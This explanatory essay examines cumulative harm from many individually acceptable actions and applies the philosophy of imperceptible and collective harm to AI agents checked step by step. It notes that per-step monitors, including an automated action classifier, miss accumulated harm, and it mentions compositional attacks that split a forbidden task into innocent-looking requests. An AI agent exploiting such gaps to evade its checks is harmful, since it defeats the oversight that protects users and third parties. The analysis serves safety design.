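# Cumulative harm from many individually acceptable agent actions

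## How acceptable steps add up to serious harm

Cumulative harm is the combined harm from a series of actions. It can be severe even when each action is small, lawful and reasonable by itself. Many cars together can pollute a city's air, and many boats can empty a fishing ground, though no single car or boat does so alone. Economists and ecologists have written about this pattern since the 1960s, and moral philosophers argue over who, if anyone, does wrong in such cases. It has become a practical question for artificial intelligence because AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions. A system that edits files, buys goods or sends messages may take thousands of actions in a day. One natural safeguard is to check each action before it happens, but even if every check is correct, the actions can together cause severe harm.

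### Agents, steps and checks

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course on the subject, sets out this vocabulary. An agent observes the state of the world and chooses an action, which may change that state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, written τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), where s is a state and a is an action. A step is a single action in that sequence, such as a command, a purchase or a message.

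A per-step check is a test that judges a step by its own harm, without a record of earlier steps. The simplest kind is a per-step limit, which forbids any step whose harm exceeds a fixed amount. An office has a per-step limit on spending if it lets staff spend up to £50 without asking and never looks at the monthly total.

Real safeguards are often a little better than this. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user to approve actions one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a newer arrangement in which an automated check reviews each action, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones. This check takes some account of earlier steps, since the documentation quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) says that a second model reads the conversation before each action runs. However, the model checks whether the current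 action strays beyond the task, touches unfamiliar infrastructure or seems to follow hostile instructions, and none of these criteria keeps a running total of harm across actions.

### A pump and the neighbours' wells

Suppose an AI agent pumps groundwater for a farm. Each draw earns the farm 1 unit and lowers the water table, the level below which water fills the ground, by 0.1 mm. The owner has set a per-step limit of 1 mm. The neighbours' wells fail once the water table has fallen 500 mm, which costs them 20,000 units. This example ignores natural refilling.

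| Draws so far | Fall in the water table | Farm's earnings | Neighbours' loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 mm | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 1,000 | 100 mm | 1,000 | 0 | +1,000 |
| 4,999 | 499.9 mm | 4,999 | 0 | +4,999 |
| 5,000 | 500 mm | 5,000 | 20,000 | −15,000 |

Every draw, from the first to the last, was a tenth of what the limit allowed and earned one unit. The agent never disobeyed, the gauge was always accurate, and the check worked as its designer intended all 5,000 times.

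Part of the problem is that the agent's objective adds up benefits across actions, but the limit does not add up costs. A reinforcement-learning agent aims to maximize its return, the sum of its rewards over the trajectory. Its return therefore includes the earnings from every draw, while the limit applies to each draw's 0.1 mm separately.

The example is simpler than real situations because it has one pump, a known breaking point, and a loss measured in the same units as the gain. An agent working in an office or on a company's servers would rarely face a situation with any of these features.

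### What counts as harm

The figure of 20,000 units rests on a comparison: the neighbours are that much worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account of harm. An action harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the account into a number by comparing what happened with what would have happened under some default action:

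harm = the average of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

Here U measures how well off the person is, and the average is taken over what might have happened under the default. The "max" keeps benefits from cancelling harms. In the paper's medical example, half the patients with a disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% and leaves the rest as they were, while another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both give 80% survival. But half of those killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so it harms 10% of patients, while the first harms none.

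Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) do not accept this. In *Quantifying Harm*, they compare all the options at once instead of comparing each with no treatment, and get 16% and 20% for the same two drugs. They also quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who surveyed attempts to define harm and found "a mess". Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, discuss the difficulty most relevant to cumulative harm. Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. The victim would still have died without one of the shots, so the comparative account implies that neither shooting harms him.

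The same difficulty arises with the pump, where comparing the outcome with and without each draw can overcount or undercount the harm. If the pump stops at exactly 5,000 draws, removing any one of them would reduce the fall to 499.9 mm and the wells would survive. By this test, each draw did 20,000 units of harm, which adds up to 100 million units when the actual loss was 20,000. If the pump runs to 6,000 draws, removing any one still leaves 5,999 and the wells fail anyway, so by the same test no draw did any harm.

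One reply, which goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that several events can together harm a person even if none does so alone. In Carlson and colleagues' version, a group of events harms someone if that person would have been better off without the whole group, and the same is not true of any smaller part of it. The second condition keeps irrelevant events, such as a blackbird singing nearby, out of the group. With 6,000 draws, any 1,001 count as a harmful group but, oddly, all 6,000 together do not. Attempts to fix this create worse problems. Suppose a patient takes two painkillers, which cure a headache but cause heartburn, when one would have cured it without heartburn. On the revised accounts that Carlson and colleagues examine, the two pills together both harm and benefit the patient overall, which looks like a contradiction.

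Agent designers can use a simpler accounting of harm. The cumulative harm of a series of steps is how much worse the world is with the whole series than with none of it. For the pump, that is 20,000 units, whether it stops at 5,000 draws or 6,000. The marginal harm of a step is the extra harm it does given the steps already taken. This is zero for each of the first 4,999 draws, 20,000 for the next, and zero for every draw after that. Marginal harms always sum to the cumulative harm, so no harm is counted twice. But this method assigns the entire loss to draw 5,000, which differs from the others only in when it occurs, so it is an unsatisfying way to decide which draws were wrong.

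### Four ways small effects combine

Sometimes the effects of individual steps simply add up. A person who takes £2 a day from a shared account without telling the other owner has taken £730 by the end of the year. Each withdrawal is exactly as small as it seems, but the total goes unnoticed because nobody adds them up.

In some cases, each step does more damage than the last. An extra car delays nobody on an empty road, but at rush hour it delays many others. If total harm grows with the square of the number of steps, the hundredth step does 199 times as much damage as the first (100² − 99² = 199). A designer who assumed that late steps do as much harm as early ones would badly underestimate the harm of the late steps.

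Harm can also have a tipping point, an accumulated amount at which one more step causes a large jump in harm. A bookshelf might hold forty books and come off the wall when the forty-first is added. Tipping points are hard to learn about from experience because no harm occurs before the jump. After 4,999 draws, the farm could truthfully report that its pumping had never harmed a neighbour.

Each change may also be too small to notice. If a room cools by a hundredth of a degree each minute, nobody in it can feel the difference from one minute to the next, but after five hours it is three degrees colder and people feel cold. Moral philosophers disagree about whether a difference that nobody can detect does any harm.

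These patterns overlap because the last concerns what people can perceive, while the others concern how harm grows. At the farm, small drops in the water table add up, the harm begins only at a tipping point, and a neighbour with a measuring line would not notice a drop of 0.1 mm.

### One agent many times, or many agents once

The table would look the same if 5,000 farms each made one draw, but the farmers would be in a different position from a single agent that makes every draw. The agent could keep count, and it can stop the fall by stopping its own draws. One farmer among 5,000 controls a five-thousandth of the fall and may not know how many others are pumping. A single farmer who holds back saves the wells if there are exactly 5,000 farms, but if there are 6,000, at least 1,000 others must hold back too. So the lone agent needs a memory and a reason to use it, whereas the farmers need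 a way to agree. Many copies of one AI model running at once under the same policy don't fit either description neatly.

The idea was first used to describe the combined choices of many agents. In the 1950s a passenger railway served Ithaca, New York, in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, and people who could travel by car, bus or air often did. The line closed in May 1959 for lack of revenue, to the dismay of those same travellers, as Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts. Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University, used the episode in a 1966 essay to illustrate what he called the "tyranny of small decisions". Each traveller chose only how to make one trip, but together those choices determined whether the railway survived. If a hundred consumers each choose some option, Kahn wrote, it does not follow that they "would have voted for that outcome" had anyone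 put the large decision to them.

Kahn attributes the harm to a mismatch of scale. Travelers chose whether to buy each ticket, but they were never asked whether Ithaca should have a railway, so nobody answered that question. He also proposed testing for market failure by asking how much each resident would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. If the pledges exceeded what people actually spent on fares, the market had failed them. Kahn believed the pledges would have been higher, but the evidence he offered was introspection, and it is easy to overstate how much one values a train one seldom takes.

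William Odum, an ecologist at the University of Virginia, applied the argument to the environment. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half the marshland on the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared. In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, Odum (1982) explains that landowners and officials converted hundreds of small tracts separately, and that together these conversions amounted to a large decision nobody had made. Drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami, added one at a time, damaged the Florida Everglades in the same way. Odum also cites the misuse of groundwater as an example.

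Odum thought that the public would "probably" have chosen to preserve the marshes if asked. He was guessing, with no survey to support him. The marshes were lost whether or not he was right, but the claim that losing them was a mistake depends partly on his guess, since each conversion also gave somebody a house or a field. He proposed that higher levels of government set limits on the lower ones, and that scientists and planners study whole systems. He was not hopeful, because agencies get tangled in procedure and leave decisions to the lower levels by default, and politicians find it easier to rule on one tract of land than on a coast.

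For many years, until a revision in 2020, US environmental rules required federal agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions. The rules' definition of cumulative impact, reproduced on a Lewis & Clark Law School blog, included "individually minor but collectively significant actions", regardless of who took them. Checking each step separately leaves out these combined effects.

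Similar arguments have since appeared about AI. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is kind, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the replies may make every other reading of the quarrel harder to consider. This is a scenario they propose to investigate, not one they observed. They argue more firmly that a sample of acceptable outputs does not show that a system is safe for sustained use. Such harm is also hard to establish, they explain, because there is no single bad answer to inspect, and a user who grows isolated may have turned to the assistant because of the isolation. Coding agents, by contrast, leave an end state to examine, so Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, judge them by what a whole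 run has done to a project's files and data.

### One disastrous step, and plans in innocent pieces

Cumulative harm differs from a single catastrophic act, such as an agent wiping a company's database with one careless command. A per-step check could have stopped that command if somebody had estimated the damage correctly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws the same distinction at the scale of civilisation, between "decisive" catastrophes, which happen in one abrupt event, and "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes collapse. The trigger can make an accumulative disaster look decisive. Someone who saw only the step that triggered the harm would blame that step, but a rule against steps of that kind would also have forbidden the first, acceptable one.

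A long task can also end in one bad step without any harm having accumulated. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate computers on tasks that take at least 10 to 12 steps across two applications. The danger is in the final, irreversible confirmation, and an agent can't recognize it from any single screen. It has to combine a fact about a person from one page with a fact about an object from another, much as a shopper would have to connect a guest's allergy with a list of ingredients. The earlier steps do no damage, so an agent that understood the last step would not need to keep a tally of the others.

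An attacker who wants an agent to do something forbidden may split the task into requests that would each pass inspection. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, count the limited defences against such "compositional attacks" among the field's significant gaps. Because the attacker is hiding a plan, a defender can look for signs of it, such as an odd order of requests or parts that make sense only together. The pump case has no such signs, because the draws are all alike, each makes sense without the others, and the agent is only trying to water the crops. A record of earlier steps would help against both problems, but in the pump's record the only sign of harm would be the number of draws.

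## Does a difference nobody can detect do any harm?

At the farm, a single draw did all the damage, but pain doesn't seem to work like this. An electric current through someone's body can rise from zero to an agonizing level in steps so small that the victim never feels a change from one to the next. If we count each step as harmless because the victim can't detect it, then it seems that nobody has harmed the victim.

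### The harmless torturers

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gave the problem its best-known form. In the "Bad Old Days", a thousand torturers each have their own victim, who starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but is in severe pain by evening.

Each torturer then switches to pressing a button once, which turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Each victim's switch is still turned a thousand times, so the victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers.

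The machines make a million turns a day under either arrangement. "It made no difference" is an absurd excuse from someone who turned one victim's switch a thousand times. It sounds a little better from someone who pressed a button once, but Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly after the change as before it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover had already examined this excuse in his 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it".

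### The excuse as an argument

In *Against the no-difference argument*, Elga (2023) illustrates the excuse with a case involving one victim. A thousand people each decide independently whether to raise a hand, and the number of hands raised sets the level of a "discomfort machine". Level 0 causes no discomfort and level 1,000 is horrible, but the victim can't tell any level from the next. The no-difference argument goes as follows.

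1. No level of the machine is worse for the victim than the level just below it. Elga calls this No Threshold.
2. If only one person's well-being is at stake, and an act can't leave that person worse off whatever else happens, the act is permissible. Elga calls this Permissible.
3. Raising a hand moves the machine up by one level, however many others raise theirs. So raising a hand is permissible.

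The same is true of all thousand people, so by this reasoning they may permissibly inflict horrible discomfort. Similar reasoning would excuse a great deal of pollution and imply that giving help spread thinly over many people is pointless. A per-step check that counted only noticeable harm would rely on the same reasoning.

No Threshold depends on the assumption that one level can be worse than another only if the victim can tell them apart. Most critics have challenged this assumption.

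### Can pain get worse unnoticed?

Suppose that pain can't get worse unless the sufferer could notice. Then level 0 is at least as bad as level 1, level 1 is at least as bad as level 2, and so on up to level 1,000. If "at least as bad as" is transitive, meaning that it carries along a chain of comparisons, level 0 is at least as bad as level 1,000. That is absurd, so one of the two assumptions must be false. Parfit, who made the argument about thirsty men and tiny amounts of water, rejects the assumption about noticing. He holds that a pain is worse, in the sense that matters morally, if the sufferer minds it more or wants it more strongly to stop. People make small mistakes when they report their experiences, and Parfit sees no reason why they couldn't be slightly wrong about whether a pain has become worse.

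Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, doubts that allowing for mistakes about pain is enough to save transitivity, but this doubt is not a defence of the torturers. According to Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, Shrader-Frechette thinks a difference can matter if somebody could measure it, even when nobody can perceive it.

Parfit also saw that intuitions about undetectable pain are uncertain. Suppose only one torturer turns up for work and presses the button once, when natural causes have already put the victims in about as much pain as five hundred turns would. Parfit is inclined to think the act wrong but knows many people who disagree, so he prefers to condemn the Harmless Torturers for what they do as a group.

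Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, finds the idea of imperceptibly worse pain hard to take seriously. The current may be stronger and the nerves may fire faster, but pain is bad because of how it feels. Kagan attacks No Threshold by denying that a machine like Elga's could exist. Suppose we ask the victim "Are you in pain?" at every level. The answer is "no" at level 0 and "yes" at level 1,000, so it must change somewhere, and the two neighbouring levels where it changes must feel different. Kagan expects a subtler change than a sudden leap from "no" to "yes". The victim might hesitate for the first time, or report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten.

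According to Kagan, the victim may miss the difference between two neighbouring levels when comparing them only with each other, even though comparing both with some third level would reveal it. For example, if a machine has four levels, 0 to 3, and the victim can tell levels apart only when they are three steps apart, levels 2 and 3 seem the same side by side. But the victim can tell level 3 from level 0 and can't tell level 2 from level 0, so levels 2 and 3 do differ in how they feel.

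Comparing two levels with a third doesn't always reveal a difference between them. On this machine, it can't separate level 1 from level 2, because the victim can't tell either of them from level 0 or level 3. Separating them would take a fifth level. Gunnemyr objects to one version of Kagan's argument because it assumes a suitable third level is always available.

### Trouble with reports and with vague words

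The philosopher Julia Nefsky raises two further objections to Kagan. First, she questions whether a change in what the victim reports always reflects a change in what the victim feels. If pain rises smoothly and the victim can only answer "yes" or "no", the answer has to change at some point, whether or not anything special happens there. Kagan's hesitations and percentages help by making the answers finer-grained, but they are still reports.

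The other objection is that, without the reports, Kagan's argument is just the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle about vague words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains that no single grain of wheat seems able to turn a pile that isn't a heap into one that is. One grain is not a heap, so two grains are not, so three are not, and by this reasoning there are no heaps. Kagan's argument has the same form, with "not in pain" in place of "not a heap". Kagan concludes that some single step must make the difference, but other philosophers have drawn different conclusions from such chains. As Gunnemyr recounts, Peter Unger accepted that there are no heaps, and Bertrand Russell held that arguments containing vague words are neither valid nor invalid. So Kagan can't just assume that the faulty premise is the claim that no single step makes a difference.

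Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, partly supports Kagan. Three leading theories of vagueness all imply that there is a threshold somewhere on the machine. On one of them, every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. But this threshold comes from the concept of pain, and the victim need not perceive it. Anyone who believes that only perceptible differences matter can therefore accept the threshold and still deny that crossing it does harm.

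Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, tries to argue without appealing to the victim's perceptions. If A is exactly as good as B and B is exactly as good as C, then A is exactly as good as C, so a chain of exactly equal outcomes can't start well and end badly. Hedden points out that this leaves a gap, because No Threshold is only the claim that each level is *not worse* than the one below, which is weaker than the claim that they are exactly equal. Some philosophers think two things can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal, as perhaps with a career in law and a career in music. If neighbouring levels could be on a par, no level would have to be worse than the one below it, even if the machine's top level was far worse than its bottom one.

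### Elga's lottery

Elga's reply to the no-difference argument avoids these disputes. Elga imagines a lottery over the machine's levels rather than asking which step up is the bad one. The proof has three premises.

- *Harm*. If it is permissible to subject a victim to X when the alternative is Y, then X is not worse for the victim than Y. (The victim's well-being is all that is at stake, and whoever chooses knows exactly what X and Y are.)
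- *Worsen*. Take a lottery and replace one possible outcome with a much worse one that has the same chance, leaving all the other chances alone. The new lottery is worse.
- *Endpoints*. The top level of the machine is much worse than level 0.

Worsen is easiest to see with money. It would be foolish to swap a one-in-a-million chance of a billion dollars for the same chance of a year of extreme discomfort. The swap would be just as foolish if both options also carried the same chances of the same other prizes, no matter how good those prizes were or whether anyone could rank them.

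Suppose level 3 is horrible on the earlier machine with levels 0 to 3. A fair draw picks one of three tickets, and someone has to choose which of two lotteries the victim will face.

| Ticket drawn | Low lottery | High lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | level 0 | level 1 |
| 2 | level 1 | level 2 |
| 3 | level 2 | level 3 |

Assume that Permissible and No Threshold are both true.

1. By No Threshold, level 1 is not worse than level 0, level 2 is not worse than level 1, and level 3 is not worse than level 2. So whichever ticket comes up, the victim is no worse off with the High lottery. By Permissible, it is permissible to choose High over Low.
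2. By Harm, the High lottery is therefore not worse for the victim than the Low lottery.
3. Now look at the chances. Both lotteries give a one-in-three chance of level 1 and a one-in-three chance of level 2. The only difference is that Low has a one-in-three chance of level 0 where High has a one-in-three chance of level 3. By Endpoints, level 3 is much worse than level 0, so by Worsen the High lottery is worse. In Elga's notation, where Z₂ means a spell at level 2, L is the fair draw and ≺ means "is worse than", L[Z₁, Z₂, Z₃] ≺ L[Z₀, Z₁, Z₂].
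4. Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other. So if Permissible is true, No Threshold is false, and at least one level is worse than the level below it.

The same reasoning applies to the full machine, with a thousand tickets. The High lottery replaces a one-in-a-thousand chance of no discomfort with a one-in-a-thousand chance of the worst the machine can do, and both lotteries give the same chance of every level in between.

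Compared ticket by ticket, the High lottery never seems worse, but its overall chances are plainly worse. A defender of the no-difference argument could refuse to judge lotteries by their chances, and so reject Worsen. They would then have to say that the victim loses nothing when a chance of no discomfort becomes an equal chance of horrible discomfort, which is hard to believe. Someone who believes that neighbouring levels are on a par might prefer to keep No Threshold and give up Permissible. The no-difference argument needs both, so it fails in that case too.

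The proof doesn't depend on what the victim reports or on any theory of how vague words work. But it doesn't identify the level at which harm begins. On some theories of vagueness there is no particular level to identify, because it can be true that some level is worse than the one below without being true of any particular level. The proof also doesn't imply that every step up is harmful. On the small machine, all the harm might come from the step between levels 2 and 3.

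The failure of this defence also doesn't mean that raising a hand is wrong. Elga sets aside a different defence, which concedes that a single act might make a difference but holds that the chance is too small to matter. That defence depends on the expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.

### The staircase

Elga adapted the proof from an argument that uses many victims instead of many chances. In *No Free Lunch*, Barnett asks whether one drop of water, more or less, could ever change how badly a thirsty person suffers. The claim that it couldn't is called No Small Improvement. Ten thousand thirsty travellers come to a staircase with ten thousand steps, and one stands on each step. The canteen on the bottom step holds one drop, the next holds two, and so on up to ten thousand drops, which make a pint. Just before they drink, the traveller at the bottom suggests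 moving to the top while everyone else moves down one step.

No Small Improvement implies that this move hurts nobody, since each of the other travellers gives up only a single drop. The traveller who goes to the top gains nearly a pint, so the total suffering falls. But there is still one traveller on every step, and if they all feel thirst in the same way, nothing has changed except who stands where. They could repeat the move until everyone was back in their original place, and the principle would imply that the total suffering had fallen ten thousand times.

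*The Significance of Tiny Contributions* (Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson, 2021) gets the same result with three people. Suppose for simplicity that one drop makes no difference to anybody's suffering but two drops do.

| Arrangement | Alice | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 drops | 2 drops | 1 drop |
| Second | 2 drops | 1 drop | 3 drops |
| Third | 1 drop | 3 drops | 2 drops |

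When the first arrangement changes to the second, Carla gains two drops and suffers less, while Alice and Bob lose one drop each and suffer no more. So the second contains less suffering than the first. In the same way, the third contains less than the second, and the first contains less than the third, so the arrangements form a circle in which each is better than the one before.

Carlson and colleagues also look for a flaw in the staircase argument. It assumes that a group's suffering can't change unless some member's suffering does, which may be false. A committee whose members disagree might become more confused as a group when one of them grows more confident, even though no member becomes more confused. If suffering worked like this, the 9,999 travellers who move down a step could suffer more as a group without any of them suffering more individually, and their loss could cancel out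 the gain at the top.

The reply is ingenious, but a second argument avoids it. Suppose that Dee and Ed are the only sufferers, that they have 500 drops of water each, and that 100 drops is the smallest amount that affects how anyone feels. First, Dee gets 100 more drops and Ed loses 99. Dee suffers less and Ed suffers the same. Then Ed gets 100 more and Dee loses 99, which again reduces the total suffering. Both now have 501 drops. Two changes for the better have therefore given each person one extra drop, which was supposed to make no difference. Hidden suffering in a large group cannot explain this result, because each change takes water from only one person. The argument still works, with slightly different numbers, if the 100-drop threshold is imprecise.

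A defender of No Small Improvement could also respond that suffering with one extra drop is on a par with suffering without it, though Carlson and colleagues find this hard to believe when the two situations differ in only one respect, and by so little. In a 2022 reply to Barnett that Elga cites, Martin Montminy rejects both Barnett's view and the view that tiny contributions never matter. He holds that in a range of cases it is indeterminate whether a drop makes any difference.

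Barnett thought the staircase gave everyone with water to spare a simple reason to contribute, because holding back will make the travellers suffer more. Carlson and colleagues point out that this goes too far. The staircase shows that some drop makes a difference, but there might be only a few such drops among the ten thousand, so a particular contribution could still do nothing.

### What happens when an agent rounds to zero

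An AI agent that estimates the harm of each step may well round a change to zero when it is too small for anyone to notice. With the discomfort machine, the agent would estimate zero harm for each of the thousand levels and record a thousand harmless steps. No per-step limit, however strict, would catch the harm, because every estimate would be below it. Adding up the estimates wouldn't help either, because the total would also be zero.

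For an agent that scores harm with numbers, there is a quicker objection than Elga's lottery. Let C(i) be the cost of the machine running at level i. Then

C(1,000) − C(0) = [C(1) − C(0)] + [C(2) − C(1)] + … + [C(1,000) − C(999)]

because everything on the right cancels except the first and last levels. If the top level costs more than the bottom one, at least one of the brackets must be greater than zero. A designer who gives every level a number has already rejected No Threshold. Rounding each bracket to zero brings it back in as an arithmetical mistake.

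An agent that rounds each small change can miss a large total change that it would detect by rounding the level at the start and end and subtracting. Suppose the agent monitors the slowly cooling room, which loses a hundredth of a degree a minute, with a thermometer that reads to the nearest tenth. If it rounds each minute's change to the nearest tenth, it records zero three hundred times and concludes after five hours that the temperature hasn't moved. If it reads the thermometer only at the start and the end, it finds a fall of about three degrees. The thermometer is equally coarse in both cases, but the rounding errors add up only when the agent rounds every change. Kagan made much the same point about the victim when he argued that neighbouring levels can look identical until someone compares them with a level further away.

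A test of whether anyone would notice one step, with everything else held fixed, also leaves out any effect that the step may cause together with other actions. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, argues that such an effect can make an action wrong even if nobody could perceive what the action does by itself.

An agent shouldn't count every undetectable step as harmful. The farm's early draws did no harm, and most of the drops in a canteen may make no difference either. But the agent should still record the physical change each step makes. It can easily log a fall of a tenth of a millimetre in the groundwater, even when that harms nobody yet, and work out the harm from the total fall.

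## Judging a tiny act by its expected harm or by the set it belongs to

An agent that logs the total fall in the water table still has to decide whether to make the next draw, which will lower the water table by only a tenth of a millimetre. Philosophers judge such a small act in two main ways. Some judge it by its expected harm, while others condemn it if the whole set of acts it belongs to does harm.

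### A small chance of a large harm

Suppose the agent at the farm doesn't know the water level. The water table may already have fallen by any multiple of 0.1 mm from 0 to 499.9 mm, and all 5,000 possibilities are equally likely. In 4,999 of them, the next draw harms nobody. In the other one, it makes the neighbours' wells fail, causing 20,000 units of harm. The expected harm of the draw is 20,000 ÷ 5,000 = 4 units. Its benefit is only 1 unit, so the agent should leave the pump off, even though running it once more would almost certainly do no damage.

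Kagan uses reasoning of this kind to defend consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences alone make it right or wrong. The main example is a butcher who sells chickens from cruel farms and doesn't notice single sales, but orders another crate of 25 whenever 25 have sold. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one chicken's suffering. Kagan doesn't know how big the crates really are, but their size doesn't affect the result, because if every T sales lead to an order for T more chickens, the expected effect is 1/T × T = 1.

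More generally, suppose n people act, one of the acts triggers a harm B, and the acts bring a total benefit g. The expected value of each act is then (g − B)/n. For the pump, that is (5,000 − 20,000)/5,000 = −3.

Kagan then corrects the simplification that only the 25th customer makes a difference. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken, any of them could have prevented the order by staying away. If 67 people do, nobody makes a difference, because if the person who bought the fiftieth chicken had stayed away, someone else would have bought the fiftieth. A customer makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, and a customer who knows nothing about the total should still put the chance of that at 1 in 25.

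Kagan also imagines a customer who does know the total, because a reliable source has phoned and proved that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today. The 67th purchase then has no expected harm, and Kagan accepts that a consequentialist can't object to it unless it encourages other people to buy.

The argument doesn't need a single dramatic trigger. Let H(k) be the total harm after k steps, and p(k) the probability that k steps have already happened. The expected harm of one more step is the sum, over every possible k, of

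p(k) × [H(k + 1) − H(k)]

If every k from 0 to n − 1 is equally likely, each p(k) is 1/n. The middle terms cancel in the sum, which leaves [H(n) − H(0)]/n. The expected harm of one step is therefore an equal share of the total, whether the harm comes in one jump, in several, or a little at a time. But this result assumes that the harm has a definite size after every step and that the agent has no idea where in the series its step falls. Kagan's critics have attacked both assumptions.

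### Is there always a trigger?

In a 2011 reply to Kagan, Nefsky challenges the first assumption. Kagan concedes that if no single step could make a difference that matters, each step's expected harm would be zero and the slightest benefit would justify it. Kagan's argument therefore requires every harmful series to contain at least one harmful step. Nefsky denies that a change in the victim's reports proves that such a step exists.

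Spiekermann sides with Nefsky. A victim might report pain for the first time at some level and also report that it feels the same as the level before, and Spiekermann thinks both reports can be correct.

Hedden also thinks that some collective problems have no trigger, because neighbouring outcomes may be on a par, and that expected value fails in some cases with triggers because they involve infinities. With infinitely many farms, for example, each might have zero chance of making the decisive draw. Hedden nevertheless concludes that consequentialism can generally forbid people to shirk their part. Nye tries to apply expected harm directly to Nefsky's cases. If there is no precise fact about whether a step is harmful, Nye proposes using existing methods for imprecise probabilities.

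Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), thinks that the puzzling cases are misdescribed. Either many of the acts each do a very small amount of harm, or a few each do a lot, and the expected harm is much the same either way. The formula supports this for anyone who accepts that the harm has a size at every level. Nefsky's objection is therefore serious for a theory of pain, but much weaker against an agent that already scores outcomes with numbers.

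### Slack

The second assumption is more vulnerable in practice, because people often know something about where their step falls. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) gives the example of Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in a basement. He prints 20,000 at the start of every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000 to customers, and sells the rest to a neighbour who burns them in a stove. If sales to customers go above 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month.

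A customer's purchase leads to 5,000 more shirts only if exactly 18,000 other shirts sell that month. Suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000, with about 95% of months between 14,000 and 16,000. The chance is then roughly one in 80 billion, and the expected effect of a purchase is less than a ten-millionth of a shirt. On Kagan's reasoning, the customer might instead expect a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts, or one shirt on average.

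Budolfson thinks real supply chains have slack that absorbs small changes in demand, because shops and wholesalers discard some meat at every stage. Cattle ranchers also tend to raise as many animals as their land and budget allow, so a one-cent change in the price of beef hardly affects herd size. Budolfson compares a single purchase to a vote in a large election when reliable polls show one candidate clearly ahead. The slack needn't be large, as long as people can rely on it.

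This refutes the claim that an act's expected harm must always equal the average harm, but it is less convincing about meat. The T-shirt customer knows both the usual sales and the point at which Richard prints more. A shopper may know that a butcher keeps five spare chickens, but the spares only affect when the butcher orders the next crate. If the shopper doesn't know today's count, the chance that a purchase triggers an order is still 1 in 25. A buyer can put the chance far below the average only by knowing roughly how many more sales would trigger an order, or by having reason to think that the producer hardly responds to demand. Budolfson's point about ranchers concerns how producers respond to demand, so it depends on facts about the beef industry.

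At the farm, a gauge can provide the missing knowledge. If it shows that the water table has fallen 200 mm, give or take a millimetre, the next draw can't make the wells fail, so its expected harm is zero. If it shows a fall somewhere between 499.0 and 499.9 mm, there are ten equally likely positions, so the expected harm is 20,000 ÷ 10 = 2,000. An agent that assumed an expected harm of 4 in both cases would be too cautious in the first and would underestimate the harm by a factor of 500 in the second.

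Budolfson points out that slack also has an awkward moral consequence. Factory farmers could deliberately waste more animals so that no single purchase affected how many they raised. Each purchase would then have a lower expected harm, so consequentialists would have less reason to object to it, even though the farms would be causing more suffering.

In *When is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020), Chappell replies that a moral theory can acceptably imply that people shouldn't bother when they really can't help. The theory would be at fault if it implied that each person shouldn't bother but that the group ought to act. Chappell argues that slack doesn't create this mismatch, because a buffer that removes one person's reason to act also removes the group's. If no realistic number of new customers could make Richard print more shirts, they have no reason to hold back, either separately or together.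 But if 3,000 are likely to turn up, each has a real chance of making the difference.

The mismatch remains when the harm is overdetermined, meaning that there are more than enough acts to cause it, so no single one is necessary. Suppose that 6,000 farms each make one draw, and every farmer is certain that the other 5,999 will do so. Together the farmers could save the wells, but none can do it alone, so the expected harm of each draw is zero. Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, explain why this is troubling. When severe and unnecessary harm results entirely from voluntary acts, it seems we should be able to condemn at least one of them.

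### Acts that harm together

Parfit's 1984 book offers a way to condemn them all. It contains a list of five "mistakes in moral mathematics".

- *Sharing out the total.* Four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. A fifth person joins them instead of saving ten other people alone. If each of the five gets credit for twenty lives, joining looks better than saving the ten, who die for nothing.
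- *Considering only the effects of single acts.* This overlooks what several acts do together.
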